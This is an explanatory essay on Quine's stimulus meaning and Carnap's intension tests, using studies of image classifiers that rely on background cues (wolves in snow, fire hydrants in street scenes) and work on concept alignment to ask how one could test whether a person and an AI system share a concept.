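# Stimulus meaning and the testing of shared concepts in AI systems

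## What would it take for a person and a machine to share a concept?

The philosopher W. V. Quine introduced the term "stimulus meaning" in 1960. A sentence's stimulus meaning for a speaker is the sensory stimulations that would prompt the speaker to say yes to it, paired with those that would prompt a no. Quine wanted to know how far a speaker's behaviour can reveal what the speaker means. The same question now comes up about AI systems, which use words like "wolf" and "harm" fluently but may not apply them to the same things their users do.

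In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained an image classifier (a program that gives each picture one of a fixed set of labels) on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf had snow behind it, and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier gave the label "Wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, and "Husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. A person and this classifier both use the word "wolf", but the classifier would also apply it to a husky in the snow.

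Later writers tend to retell the case as an accident. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, list it alongside a fatal self-driving car crash and do not mention that Ribeiro and his co-authors chose the photographs to produce this result. Ribeiro's team wanted a bad classifier, to see whether people would notice the problem. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of which were correct, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight correct predictions were enough for ten of the students, more than a third, to trust the classifier to work in the real world, and only 12 named the snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of the pictures drove the labels, three still trusted it and 25 named the snow.

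Similar problems also occur when nobody has planted them. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked five AI models yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether an image contains a fire hydrant. Meta's Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes but only 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random pictures without one. On COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, the average rate of correct yes answers fell when a telling background cue was missing, from 96.9% to 86.4% for Qwen3.5 and from 88.0% to 67.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

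These averages describe the worst cues found, because the researchers reported the cue with the largest effect for each kind of object. The five models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Pictures that lack the usual surroundings may also be harder, though that would not explain the false yeses. Still, a model that finds a hydrant in a warehouse four times out of five is very different from the snow classifier, and its grasp of the word partly overlaps with a person's.

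### Concept, extension, intension, disposition

A *concept* here is what a speaker uses to tell which things a word applies to and to reason about those things. Someone with the concept of a bird can pick out the birds in a garden. They can also expect that a bird may well fly off, as Shea (2024) notes in *Concepts*.

The *extension* of a word is the class of things it is true of. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) uses the example of the German word "blau", whose extension is the class of all blue things. The *intension* is the condition a thing must meet for the word to apply, and it covers possible cases as well as actual ones. Carnap compares "horse" with "horse or unicorn". The two have the same extension because there are no unicorns, but their intensions differ because a unicorn would meet only the second condition. The distinction is older than these names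 for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces it through the Port-Royal Logic, John Stuart Mill and Gottlob Frege. Frege's terms are usually translated as "sense" and "reference".

The snow classifier's failure has the same structure as Carnap's pair. "Shows a wolf" and "shows snow" are true of exactly the same pictures among its 20 training photographs, so only pictures outside that set could distinguish the two conditions.

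A *disposition* is what a speaker or system would do if a given condition were met. In Shea's example, someone who thinks that a thing is a whale may be disposed to infer that it is a mammal. They have this disposition whether or not a whale ever comes up. Similarly, the classifier was disposed to label a husky in the snow "Wolf" before anyone had shown it one.

People do not share concepts perfectly either. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, review experiments in which people agree poorly about what falls under a concept and what defines it, and mostly don't notice the disagreement. In their own study, a preprint, 125 participants wrote short personal definitions. A simple classifier used these to predict the same participants' judgements about what falls under the concept, with 63% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, and the limit set by consistency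 was about 89%. The definitions may leave out much of what guides people's judgements, or converting the definitions into numbers may lose it. Either way, asking speakers to define a word seems a poor substitute for observing how they apply it.

Sharing a concept is therefore a matter of degree, and a machine that matched any one person perfectly would match that person better than other people do. Rane and colleagues propose that AI systems should share concepts with humans at least as much as humans share them with each other. They ask for stronger proof for machines, because people can assume a good deal about one another from having similar bodies and experience.

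### Three ways for concepts to differ

Concepts that go with the same word can come apart in reference, in cognitive significance, or in the conception attached to them.

A concept's reference is what it is about. Many philosophers are externalists, who think that facts outside the speaker help determine reference. Shea cites Hilary Putnam's case of two thinkers who are alike in every internal respect. One lives where the rivers and lakes hold H2O, and the other where they hold a different substance, XYZ. Their concepts refer to different liquids, although neither thinker could tell.

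Cognitive significance concerns how a thinker conceives of the thing a concept refers to. Ancient Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star (Phosphorus) and another for the evening star (Hesperus), and did not realise that both were Venus. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance only if the thinker takes it as obvious that they are about the same thing. When cognitive significance differs between people, they can misunderstand each other even if their concepts refer to the same thing. In an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, two people see a man on the train every morning and are now watching him on television without recognising him. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the screen. The other misunderstands, taking the remark to be about the man on the train, even though both are thinking of the same man.

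A conception is the information that goes with a concept, such as typical features, remembered examples, partial theories and what the thing is for. Conceptions vary widely. For example, someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles has a different conception of it than a doctor does. On the externalist view, both still refer to the same disease, which is why the doctor can correct the layperson's belief.

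A test of observable responses reveals more about a speaker's conceptions than about cognitive significance or reference. What a speaker knows or assumes about wolves largely explains why the speaker says yes to one picture and no to another, though the test shows only the part that bears on the sorting. Fear of wolves, for example, may never affect the answers. Responses can also partly reveal cognitive significance. An astronomer who looks at Venus at dusk and says yes to "Hesperus" and no to "Phosphorus" shows that he has two concepts for one planet. Reference is harder to test, at least if the externalists are right. Putnam's two thinkers might give the same answers to every sample while referring to different liquids, and the doctor and the layperson give different answers while referring to the same disease. Responses are often good evidence about reference, but they do not settle it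 by themselves.

### Language models, and the case for aligning concepts first

Most of the systems in question are language models, neural networks trained to predict text. Such a model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers usually train the model further to behave as an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank samples of the model's output, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce output that would rank well. Rane and colleagues point out that this training acts on behaviour, and that its effect on the model's concepts is unclear. A multimodal model also takes in images or sound. In the models that Hosseini and colleagues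 tested, a vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns them into numbers, which the language model processes together with the question. The answer is still text.

Pictures matter here because a text-only model has no eyes, as the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick puts it in Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*. It can receive a description of a hydrant but never a view of one, and philosophers disagree about whether a system built to predict text refers to hydrants at all or only to words. Adding images narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, with no language model involved, and found that the classifiers already depended on background cues, by about 6 percentage points on average.

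Much work on AI safety aims at value alignment, which means building systems that act on human values. Rane and colleagues argue that attempts at this are premature while people and machines divide up the world differently, because values depend on concepts. Their best illustration is a young child who sees juice poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one and believes that there is now more of it. The child and an adult could agree completely that everyone should get a fair share and still disagree about whether the shares are fair, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

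Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the argument a mathematical form. They work with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and reasons backwards to the rewards that would make those actions sensible. The standard observer computes P(R | ζ), the probability of a set of rewards R given an observed path ζ, on the assumption that the person planned with a correct model T of how the world works. Their alternative observer computes P(R, T̃ | ζ), which covers both the rewards and T̃, the simplified model that the person may really have used. They call T̃ a construal. The performance gap between the two observers can be as large as

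γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards, |R|max is the largest reward, and the last term measures how far the construal departs from the truth. The fraction grows fast: γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. But this is a ceiling, and a ceiling tells you how bad things could get, which is why they went on to a simulation.

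Suppose Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food franchise. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and Alice doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the franchise. An observer who assumes she knows about the door will conclude that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues modelled this situation with grid mazes in which some of the blocks had passable "notches", and showed each observer three paths for each of four kinds of walker. In the hard case, the walker preferred one goal but ignored the notches, and so reached that goal in only one of three mazes. The standard observer confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the observer that also modelled the walker's construal of the maze inferred the right one. Of 100 human participants who judged the same paths, 70% were right about the hard case and at least 98%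 were right about each of the others.

The paper also reports that human judgements correlated at 0.970 with the construal model and at 0.757 with the standard one. These correlations show little because they cover only four scenarios, and most of the evidence comes from the hard case. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew in advance which feature the walkers might overlook and wrote it into the model, which nobody could do for a real city.

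The result also doesn't fully support the title. Alice is missing a fact about a door, so she may share the observer's concept of an unlocked building and still be wrong about which buildings are unlocked. The analysis shows that an observer who misunderstands how a person sees the situation will misjudge the person's values. Extending this to differences in concepts is plausible but takes a further step. "Prerequisite" is also a strong word, since the successful observer worked out the rewards and the construal together. *Alignment Games* (2026) drops the fixed order and treats conceptual misalignment as something people and AI systems can repair while they work on a task. The result still supports the weaker claim that an observer with the wrong account of how someone sees the world can be confidently wrong about what that person wants.

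Repair and prevention both require a way to tell whether a concept is shared. Rane and colleagues do not accept fluent conversation as proof and want to look for a shared conceptual structure underneath it. Carnap and Quine had earlier used a more modest criterion that does not require examining internal structure. On this view, speakers show that they share a word's meaning by saying yes and no to it under the same observable conditions. If a person and the snow classifier are both shown a husky in the snow and asked "Wolf?", their answers differ.

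## How did Carnap and Quine make word meaning testable?

Carnap and Quine came to this yes-or-no criterion from opposite sides of an argument about whether meaning can be studied scientifically. They had been friends since March 1933, when Quine visited Prague and read Carnap's *Logical Syntax of Language* as Carnap's wife typed it. In his introduction to their collected letters, *Dear Carnap, Dear Van* (1990), Richard Creath finds an early source of the disagreement in lectures Quine gave in 1934. Quine still championed Carnap then, but he already expected any concept for describing language to have behavioural or other empirical criteria.

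By 1947 Quine had rejected one of Carnap's central concepts, analyticity. An analytic sentence is true because of what its words mean, whatever the world is like, as "All bachelors are unmarried" seems to be. Quine attacked the concept publicly in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He also doubted synonymy, or sameness of meaning, since calling that sentence analytic presupposes that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" mean the same.

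Quine put his complaint about synonymy most plainly in an essay on linguistics in *From a Logical Point of View* (1953). A linguist is compiling a dictionary of Kalaba, an invented language, by matching what people say with what is going on around them. This works for rabbits, apples and the weather, because people everywhere tend to pick these out in much the same way. But no two situations are exactly alike, so the linguist has to look for likeness in the relevant respects, and many of those are hidden in the speaker as a result of past experience. The further a sentence is from reporting something in plain view, the more the linguist relies on imagining himself in the speaker's place and on keeping the dictionary simple. Quine writes on page 63 that someone who estimates the size of Hercules from his foot may get it wrong, but there is a Hercules to be wrong about, whereas the dictionary-maker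 has nothing to be wrong about until somebody defines synonymy.

Carnap first answered that analyticity makes sense only for a language with explicit rules, in a reply that he never published but that *Dear Carnap, Dear Van* now includes. Quine had discussed whether it is analytic that everything green is extended in space. Carnap replied that whoever sets up the language can decide whether a green point would merely be surprising or is ruled out by the meaning of "green". Until someone decides, he held, "green" has no fully clear meaning.

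But nobody designed natural languages such as German. In July 1954 Carnap wrote to ask which of Quine's arguments were about natural languages and which were about codified ones. Quine replied that he was not limiting himself to natural languages, but that he was excluding languages that come with a ready-made list of their analytic sentences. That December, a journal received Carnap's article on natural languages. Carnap explains on page 35 that he did not think a concept needs a behavioural test to be useful, but supplying one might be the simpler way to meet the objection.

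### Karl and the unicorn

The linguist in Carnap's article knows no German and studies how one man, Karl, uses it at one time. To estimate the extension of "Hund" (dog) for Karl, the linguist sorts things into three classes: those Karl will apply the word to, those he denies it of, and those he won't commit himself on. The larger the third class, the vaguer the word. The estimate can be wrong, because Karl may misjudge what he is looking at and because he responds to only a sample of the world's dogs. Carnap assumed that Quine accepted all this as ordinary empirical work.

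Carnap and Quine disagreed about the next step, which is choosing between definitions that apply to the same things. Suppose two linguists agree about everything in the world to which Karl would apply "Pferd", but one writes "horse" in the dictionary and the other writes "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, the two entries have the same extension, and showing Karl actual things can't settle which is right. Carnap read Quine as holding that the linguists are therefore just choosing, perhaps for simplicity, and that neither can be mistaken.

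Carnap's solution (p. 38) is to ask about cases that may not exist. The linguist can describe, in German, an animal like a horse with a single horn on its forehead, point to an actual horse and tell Karl to imagine it with a horn, or show him a picture of a unicorn. He then asks whether Karl would call such a thing "Pferd". A yes supports "horse or unicorn" and a no supports "horse", so the two entries are different empirical hypotheses.

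The same point holds for words that are true of nothing. "Einhorn" means unicorn and "Kobold" means goblin, and both have an empty extension. If linguists could test only extension, they would have no evidence against a dictionary that swapped the two. Carnap doubts that any linguist would accept such a dictionary, and he asks whether someone who had learned both languages by using them would accept it.

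To find out what a word applies to, the linguist starts with something Karl already calls by that name and varies its size, shape and colour. The variations need not be physically possible. If Karl believes that every horse has some feature by a law of nature, the linguist asks him to consider a thing that is otherwise a horse but lacks it.

These questions reveal vagueness that actual cases don't. Karl hardly ever hesitates over "Mensch" (human being), because living animals are clearly either human or not. He may well hesitate over a creature halfway between a man and a lion, or a man and a hawk, since he has never had a reason to decide whether the word applies. Carnap concludes that Karl doesn't completely understand his own word. On page 42, Carnap allows for this by giving a word two conditions instead of one. Karl is disposed to apply the word to anything that meets the first condition,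 F₁, and to deny it of anything that meets the second, F₂. Anything that meets neither is in the *zone of vagueness*, where Karl gives no verdict.

Carnap points out that ordinary people talk about things that don't exist whenever they compare plans or discuss dreams and fairy tales, which answers the objection that they would refuse to. If Karl were unusually stubborn, the linguist could lie and claim to have seen a unicorn.

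Carnap's procedure answers the charge that nothing in Karl's behaviour could favour one dictionary entry over another, but it doesn't show that his behaviour reveals meaning alone. If Karl says the horned animal is not a "Pferd", the word may exclude horns for him, or he may have read somewhere that a horn is the mark of a different species. Carnap knew that ignorance of the facts affects a speaker's answers, but set it aside "for simplicity" when he defined his three classes. Quine later argued that nobody can fully separate what a speaker means from what the speaker believes about the facts.

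### A robot with three inputs

Carnap regarded a language as a system of dispositions, and he thought any disposition could be investigated in two ways. The *behaviouristic* way to find out whether a car can accelerate at a certain rate on a level road is to drive it and see. *Structure analysis* is to examine the engine and calculate what the car would do. Both methods apply in principle to a speaker, but Carnap thought physiologists knew far too little about the brain to use structure analysis on Karl. So on page 43 he replaced Karl with a robot and supposed that the investigator had its blueprint.

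The robot has three input organs. Organ A sees objects. Organ B reads descriptions, given as written marks or holes in a punched card. Organ C receives a predicate, the word under test. A and B never work at the same time, so each trial combines a word at C with either an object or a description. The robot then affirms that the word applies, denies it, or abstains. It might abstain because it has seen too little of the object or because the description doesn't settle whether the word applies.

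The investigator begins with organ A, perhaps by showing the robot coloured cards while presenting a colour word at C. Once these trials let him provisionally interpret some words, he can combine those words into descriptions for B. A description must not contain the word under test, because a robot's agreement that a unicorn is a unicorn doesn't show how it uses the word. Organ B lets the investigator ask the robot about things he cannot show it, as the German description did with Karl.

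With the blueprint, the investigator may not need to run the trials. He can use it and the laws of physics to work out which objects at A would lead the robot to affirm the word and which would lead it to deny the word. This gives him the two conditions F₁ and F₂, with the zone of vagueness between them. For colour words, the zone may turn out to be narrow if he has enough colour samples. He then does the same for B, and might find that the robot affirms a word if and only if the description logically implies one condition, G₁, and denies it if and only if the description implies another, G₂. Carnap judges this method more powerful than running trials because a calculation can give a general answer. The investigator can even calculate how the robot would respond to a unicorn at A, although nobody can put one there.

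Calculations about organ A have a limit, which Carnap illustrates on page 45. Suppose that the robot contains iron cogwheels, and that the investigator uses the law that iron is solid at 60 °F to work out that they won't melt. If he then assumes that a piece of liquid iron at 60 °F is in front of A, his premises contradict each other, and he could derive any response from them. Calculations about organ B avoid this problem because the investigator assumes only that a card with the description "liquid iron at 60 °F" is at B, and such a card can exist. The robot draws its conclusion from the description without using the law, and its answer shows whether the word at C covers this impossible substance.

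Carnap took the robot to show that intension need not be private or mental, since the concept applies to a machine. But he assumed that the robot already uses a language, that its words stand for observable properties, and that an investigator can derive its answers from a blueprint. Investigators may not be able to learn as much from the inside of a trained neural network.

### Asking "Gavagai?"

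In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) gives his linguist much less to start with. The linguist arrives among people whose language no outsider has learned, without an interpreter or a dictionary, and has to work from what strikes the speakers' senses and what they visibly do. Quine calls this task *radical translation*. He admits that nobody does it in so pure a form, because a linguist can usually find some chain of interpreters (p. 28).

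A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To get further, he has to ask questions as well as listen. Quine explains why on page 29, using three foreign sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The table below illustrates his point with a few scenes, using English words in place of the foreign ones. The second column gives what a speaker says unprompted, and the other columns give what the same speaker would answer to a question.

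| Scene | Remark | "Rabbit?" | "Animal?" | "White?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White rabbit | "Rabbit" | yes | yes | yes |
| Brown rabbit | "Rabbit" | yes | yes | no |
| White goat | "Animal" | no | yes | yes |
| Brown goat | "Animal" | no | yes | no |
| White cloth | "White" | no | no | yes |
| Empty grass | none | no | no | no |

A linguist who only listens hears "Animal" just when there is a goat and "White" just when there is a cloth, so he could reasonably write "goat" and "cloth" in his dictionary. People make one remark at a time, so the scenes in which they volunteer "Rabbit" never overlap with those in which they volunteer "Animal", even though every rabbit is an animal. Their answers to questions do overlap. In the order of the table, "Rabbit" gets YYNNNN, "Animal" gets YYYYNN and "White" gets YNYNYN. Every scene with a yes to "Rabbit" also has a yes to "Animal", while "White" gets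 a yes in half the scenes with a yes to "Rabbit", half those with a yes to "Animal" and one scene with a no to both.

The linguist's choice of scenes also matters. Suppose he has heard "Gavagai" in front of the white rabbit and is considering all three translations. A yes in front of the brown rabbit would exclude only "White", while a no in front of the white goat would exclude both "Animal" and "White". No choice among these six scenes could distinguish "Rabbit" from "Rabbit or unicorn" or "Rabbit or hare", because these translations would all get YYNNNN.

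All this assumes that the linguist can recognise a yes. Quine warns against relying on gestures, since the Turkish gestures for yes and no are nearly the reverse of the English ones. If speakers keep answering the linguist's questions with "Evet" or "Yok", he can repeat their remarks back to them and see which word they reply with, since people usually agree with what they have just said. He can also answer their remarks with each word and see which one leaves them calmer. Neither test is conclusive, and he may have to change his guess about which word means yes if his later work runs into extraordinary trouble.

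### From yes and no to a stimulus meaning

A list of yeses is not yet what Quine wants. Suppose the linguist asks whether someone is away tracking a giraffe, and someone is. The speaker will say yes after each of the six scenes, YYYYYY, and the next day, when the tracker is back, NNNNNN. The scenes have nothing to do with it. Quine therefore requires that a stimulation *prompt* the answer, and on page 32 he builds a test for this into his definition. A stimulation σ belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence S if, and only if, there is some stimulation σ′ for which the following would happen:

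1. The speaker receives σ′, the linguist asks S, and the speaker says no.
2. The speaker then receives σ, the linguist asks S again, and the speaker says yes.

The *negative stimulus meaning* is defined the same way, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The *stimulus meaning* of S is the ordered pair of these two classes, affirmative first.

Let the six scenes stand in for stimulations. The linguist shows the speaker empty grass, asks "Rabbit?" and gets a no, then shows the brown rabbit and gets a yes. So the brown rabbit goes into the affirmative class. Reversing the order puts the empty grass into the negative class. Going through all six scenes gives this result for "Rabbit":

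⟨{white rabbit, brown rabbit}, {white goat, brown goat, white cloth, empty grass}⟩

No pair of the six scenes changes the answer to the giraffe sentence, so none of them belongs to either class. Seeing the tracker walk home would change the answer from yes to no, so that stimulation belongs to the negative class.

The scenes are a simplification, because stimulations are not rabbits or goats. A convincing fake would prompt the same yes as a real rabbit, and a real rabbit in bad light might prompt nothing. Quine identifies a visual stimulation with the changing pattern of light that reaches the eyes over a short time, and in an ideal experiment a blindfold would come before and after it. He doesn't use a single instant because a rabbit image flashed in an otherwise rabbitless sequence might not get a yes, although the same image would in a more natural sequence. He includes the whole field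 of view, since a sentence like "Fine weather" depends on no particular part of it. He defines stimulation at the surface of the body because he is studying habits that society has taught the speaker and that other people can check, while the private wiring behind those habits may differ from person to person. The other senses count as well, though Quine says little about the details.

The word "would" in the definition makes stimulus meaning dispositional, and Quine compares it to solubility. Most of the stimulations in a stimulus meaning will never occur, which is one reason he treats a stimulation as a repeatable pattern instead of a dated event. The linguist can only sample these patterns and generalise from the sample.

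Quine needs both classes, the stimulations after which a speaker says yes to a sentence and those after which the speaker says no, because neither class determines the other. A speaker may give no verdict after a poor glimpse, and a sufficiently shocking sight would leave the speaker speechless, so some stimulations belong to neither class. No stimulation can belong to both, because if a speaker says yes after a stimulation and later says no after the same one, Quine concludes that the sentence has changed its meaning for that speaker.

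For this reason a stimulus meaning must be dated. Quine's full specification, on page 33, is the stimulus meaning of sentence S for speaker a at time t, modulo n seconds. The modulus, n, is the length of the longest stimulation that counts as present, and anything earlier belongs to the speaker's past. The investigator chooses n, and the choice can affect whether two speakers count as having received the same stimulation. Suppose a speaker has been watching rabbits on a hillside for several minutes and now sees the grass twitch. With a modulus of ten seconds, the stimulation is only the twitch. With a modulus of ten minutes, it also includes the earlier rabbits, so a newcomer who sees only the twitch has received a different stimulation.

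Stimulus meaning is also more informative about some sentences than about others. "Gavagai", "Red" and "His face is dirty" are *occasion sentences*. A speaker gives a verdict on one only after a stimulation that prompts it, and needs a new stimulation each time. With a *standing sentence*, the speaker can repeat an earlier verdict unprompted. New experience may still change that verdict, as it does yearly for "The crocuses are out" and daily for "*The Times* has come". The physicists Michelson and Morley rejected the standing sentence "There is ether drift", a claim about the medium that supposedly carried light, after a stimulation involving an elaborate optical instrument.

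The distinction between occasion and standing sentences is one of degree. The more often stimulation can prompt a new verdict on a sentence, the closer it is to an occasion sentence, and where the line falls depends on the modulus. Many stimulations have no bearing on a given standing sentence, just as the six scenes have none on the giraffe. Two standing sentences may therefore differ greatly in meaning while their stimulus meanings show little of the difference. Quine concentrates on occasion sentences, where the stimulus meaning covers all of the speaker's current dispositions to say yes or no.

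### What the speaker already knows

Even for "Gavagai", a stimulus meaning includes more than most people would call meaning. A speaker who saw rabbits near this spot earlier may say yes to "Gavagai" after seeing only a movement in the grass. The linguist, who did not see those rabbits, would not say yes to "Rabbit" on the same evidence. Quine calls such background knowledge *collateral information*. The linguist can filter out this instance of it by asking other speakers, or the same speaker on another day.

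Varying the speakers doesn't help the linguist when they all share the same background information. On page 37 Quine imagines a *rabbit-fly*, an insect that all the local people associate with rabbits and can recognise from some way off by its long wings and erratic flight. When they glimpse an animal that they can't make out, but see the fly clearly nearby, they say yes to "Gavagai". The linguist has never heard of the fly, so he would not say yes to "Rabbit".

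A bystander can have the same effect. If someone points to a half-hidden animal and says "Gavagai", a local speaker who sees and hears this will probably say yes when the linguist asks "Gavagai?" Most English speakers would not say yes to "Rabbit?" in the same situation, because they don't understand the bystander's word. The pointing and the word are part of the stimulation, so that stimulation belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" for the local speaker but not to that of "Rabbit" for most English speakers.

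Quine argues on page 38 that, for knowledge everybody shares, no experiment could support a distinction between the meaning of "Gavagai" and evidence of a rabbit, such as the fly or the bystander. People's coming to rely on the fly can be described as learning a fact about rabbits and using it, or as slightly changing the meaning of "Gavagai" so that a poor glimpse together with the fly was now enough. A complete record of how their answers changed would fit both descriptions. Quine concedes that dispositions include knowledge of the world, but says "they contain it in a solution which there is no precipitating".

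A defender of the distinction between meaning and knowledge could look at which answers speakers take back. Speakers who said yes when they saw the fly will say no once they see clearly that the animal near it is a goat, which suggests that they were treating the fly as a clue to a rabbit. But speakers will also take back a yes after a good look at what seems to be a rabbit, if they touch it and find that it is papier-mâché. This shows that some stimulations outweigh others, but not where meaning stops and knowledge begins. Carnap's linguist could instead ask the speaker to suppose that the flies had no connection with rabbits, and see whether the answer changes. He would need a good deal of shared language to ask this, and Quine could reply that the speaker's answer again draws on other beliefs.

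Even "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" therefore can't be expected to match exactly. Some mismatches have little to do with either meaning or knowledge of rabbits. A sight may stun one speaker into silence but not another. A hunter may say no even though he can plainly see the rabbit's ears, because he thinks the linguist is looking for something to shoot and the animal is in the wrong position. Quine keeps his definition but changes his account of how translators use it. On page 40, he has the linguist look for stimulus meanings that approximately coincide and explain away the remaining differences. The linguist varies the speakers and the times, doesn't ask about poor glimpses, and attributes the occasional effect of a rabbit-fly to some unknown interference, which he hopes to clear up once he knows the language well enough to ask about it.

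Quine adds that in practice the linguist is much less careful. He expects people in rabbit country to have a short expression for rabbits, so after hearing "Gavagai" once, he asks about it in a couple of situations that would exclude "White" and "Animal", and settles on "Rabbit". This is sensible, but his confidence comes partly from an assumption about people, and he would have less reason for it if the speaker were less like him.

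### "Red", "Rabbit" and "Bachelor"

How close a match the linguist can expect depends on the sentence. Collateral information has little influence on "Red" because a look is usually enough, although odd lighting can occasionally persuade someone that a thing isn't the colour it seems. It has more influence on "Rabbit" and most of all on "Bachelor". A face can prompt a yes to "Bachelor?", but only because the speaker recognises a friend and already knows he is unmarried. Two people with different friends will often disagree about "Bachelor?" when shown photographs of strangers and acquaintances, although both know what the word means.

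An *observation sentence* is an occasion sentence whose stimulus meaning hardly varies with collateral information. This definition relies on a distinction between meaning and information that Quine distrusts, so on page 43 he gives a behavioural version, in which an occasion sentence is more observational the more nearly its stimulus meanings coincide for different speakers. On a strict standard only "Red" qualifies, and on a looser one "Rabbit" and "The tide is out" do too, but not "There is a famous novelist on board". Quine thinks stimulus meaning is a reasonable notion of meaning for observation sentences. Scientists tend to fall back on these sentences when colleagues doubt what they say, because well-placed observers will nearly always agree about them.

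Speakers may also disagree because a word is vague. For example, people draw the line between red and orange in different places. Such disagreement increases smoothly as the colour shifts, and each speaker tends to hesitate near the border. By contrast, someone who knows that a man is single has no reason to hesitate over "Bachelor". Quine suggests that an investigator could give slow answers less weight, so that vagueness would have little effect on the comparison. A good translation of "Red" then has roughly the same clear cases and doubtful cases.

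How observational a sentence is also depends on the modulus. With a long modulus, the rabbits that a speaker saw a few minutes ago count as part of the present stimulation. If he and a newcomer then give different answers to a twitch in the grass, they no longer count as disagreeing, because they are responding to different stimulations. A modulus long enough to cover the time it takes to get to know people would make even "Bachelor" more observational.

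Quine admits that his measure detects only information that differs between speakers. All the locals know about the rabbit-fly, for example, so that knowledge doesn't make "Gavagai" any less observational among them. A high score may therefore reflect shared beliefs as well as shared meaning.

Comparing two sentences for one speaker works better. Whatever face the linguist shows, a person who says yes to "Bachelor" will say yes to "Unmarried man". The two sentences can therefore have the same stimulus meaning for each member of a community, even though the members disagree about which faces belong to bachelors. But knowledge can produce this match too. Quine's example (page 50) is a coin called an "Indian nickel" after one side and a "Buffalo nickel" after the other. An expert is so sure the two sides go together that he would dismiss as fake any coin with the Indian and a different back.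 A novice also believes that every Indian nickel is a buffalo nickel, but if he saw the odd coin, he might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel. The two phrases therefore have the same stimulus meaning for the expert but not for the novice, even if the novice never sees such a coin.

### Stimulations or descriptions

Like Carnap's unicorn, the odd nickel can separate two expressions that apply to exactly the same actual things. Quine compares the two methods on page 35 and says that both keep "unicorn" and "goblin" apart. His own method doesn't require anyone to find a unicorn, since some pattern of stimulation would prompt a yes to "Unicorn?" and not to "Goblin?". Liquid iron at 60 °F would seem to be no harder for his method, because an illusion of such iron breaks no law of physics.

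Quine thinks his definition is also firmer. Carnap's linguist has to decide which descriptions to allow, and must keep the word "unicorn" out of his description of a unicorn. Carnap only hints at how to do this, for example by mentioning size, shape and colour. His linguist also needs a language in which to ask his questions, and there isn't one at the start of radical translation. Quine's linguist can still wait for a rabbit and ask "Gavagai?".

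Carnap and Quine also disagree about who should judge what the speaker would say. Carnap's linguist describes an imaginary animal and asks Karl whether he would apply the word to it, though Karl may be mistaken about what he would say if he met the animal. Quine's linguist makes the judgement himself, from samples of what the speaker has done. He has to extrapolate to stimulations he never produces, and he relies on his own sense of similarity to do so. Quine grants that in practice his linguist would ask Carnap's questions as soon as he knew enough of the language, because asking is quicker.

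Carnap's and Quine's methods differ less than Quine suggests. He presents Carnap's method as describing circumstances to the speaker, but Carnap also allowed the linguist to show a picture of a unicorn, which requires very little German. An investigator with the robot's blueprint can also calculate its responses without asking it to describe itself. One difference that remains is that Carnap tests whether a term applies to a thing, while Quine tests whole sentences, including one-word sentences. Quine warns that this matters because two sentences can have the same stimulus meaning even if their words are not true of the same things.

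## What does a match in stimulus meaning leave undecided?

Suppose that a linguist has done everything Quine asks of him, and that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" turn out to have exactly the same stimulus meaning. He can then translate the foreign sentence as "There's a rabbit". It is tempting to go a step further and say that the word "gavagai" is true of rabbits. Quine argues on pages 51 to 53 of *Word and Object* that this doesn't follow, because the word might apply to any of these instead:

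- *Rabbit stages.* A stage is a brief slice of a rabbit's life, related to the whole rabbit roughly as one minute of a football match is to the match.
- *Undetached rabbit parts.* An ear or a leg is one of these as long as it is still on the rabbit.
- *The fusion of all rabbits.* This is a single scattered object that contains every rabbit there is. "Gavagai" would be its name, and people would say it when some of the object was in view.
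- *Rabbithood.* This is the abstract property that all rabbits have in common, and "gavagai" would again be a name.

Anyone who can see a rabbit can also see a rabbit stage, some undetached rabbit parts, a portion of the fusion of all rabbits and an instance of rabbithood. A speaker will therefore say yes and no to "Gavagai?" on the same occasions, whichever of these the word applies to. "Rabbit or hare" also fitted the answers to the linguist's first few scenes, but he could test that translation by showing the speaker a hare. No scene would show whether the word applies to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts.

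Quine doesn't object to a working linguist writing "rabbit" in his dictionary, but points out that the linguist is assuming the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts. On page 74, Quine describes the preference for whole objects as a rule that linguists follow, which is harmless unless someone mistakes it for a law about how people speak.

### "Is this the same gavagai?"

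Pointing doesn't help the linguist. If he points at a rabbit, he is also pointing at a rabbit stage and at several rabbit parts, and if he points at just the ear, he is still pointing at a rabbit.

Questions about sameness would help the linguist if he could ask them. He could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The answer should be yes if gavagais are rabbits and no if they are rabbit parts, since an ear and a foot are different parts. He could also point to one rabbit twice, a minute apart, to find out whether gavagais are rabbits or rabbit stages.

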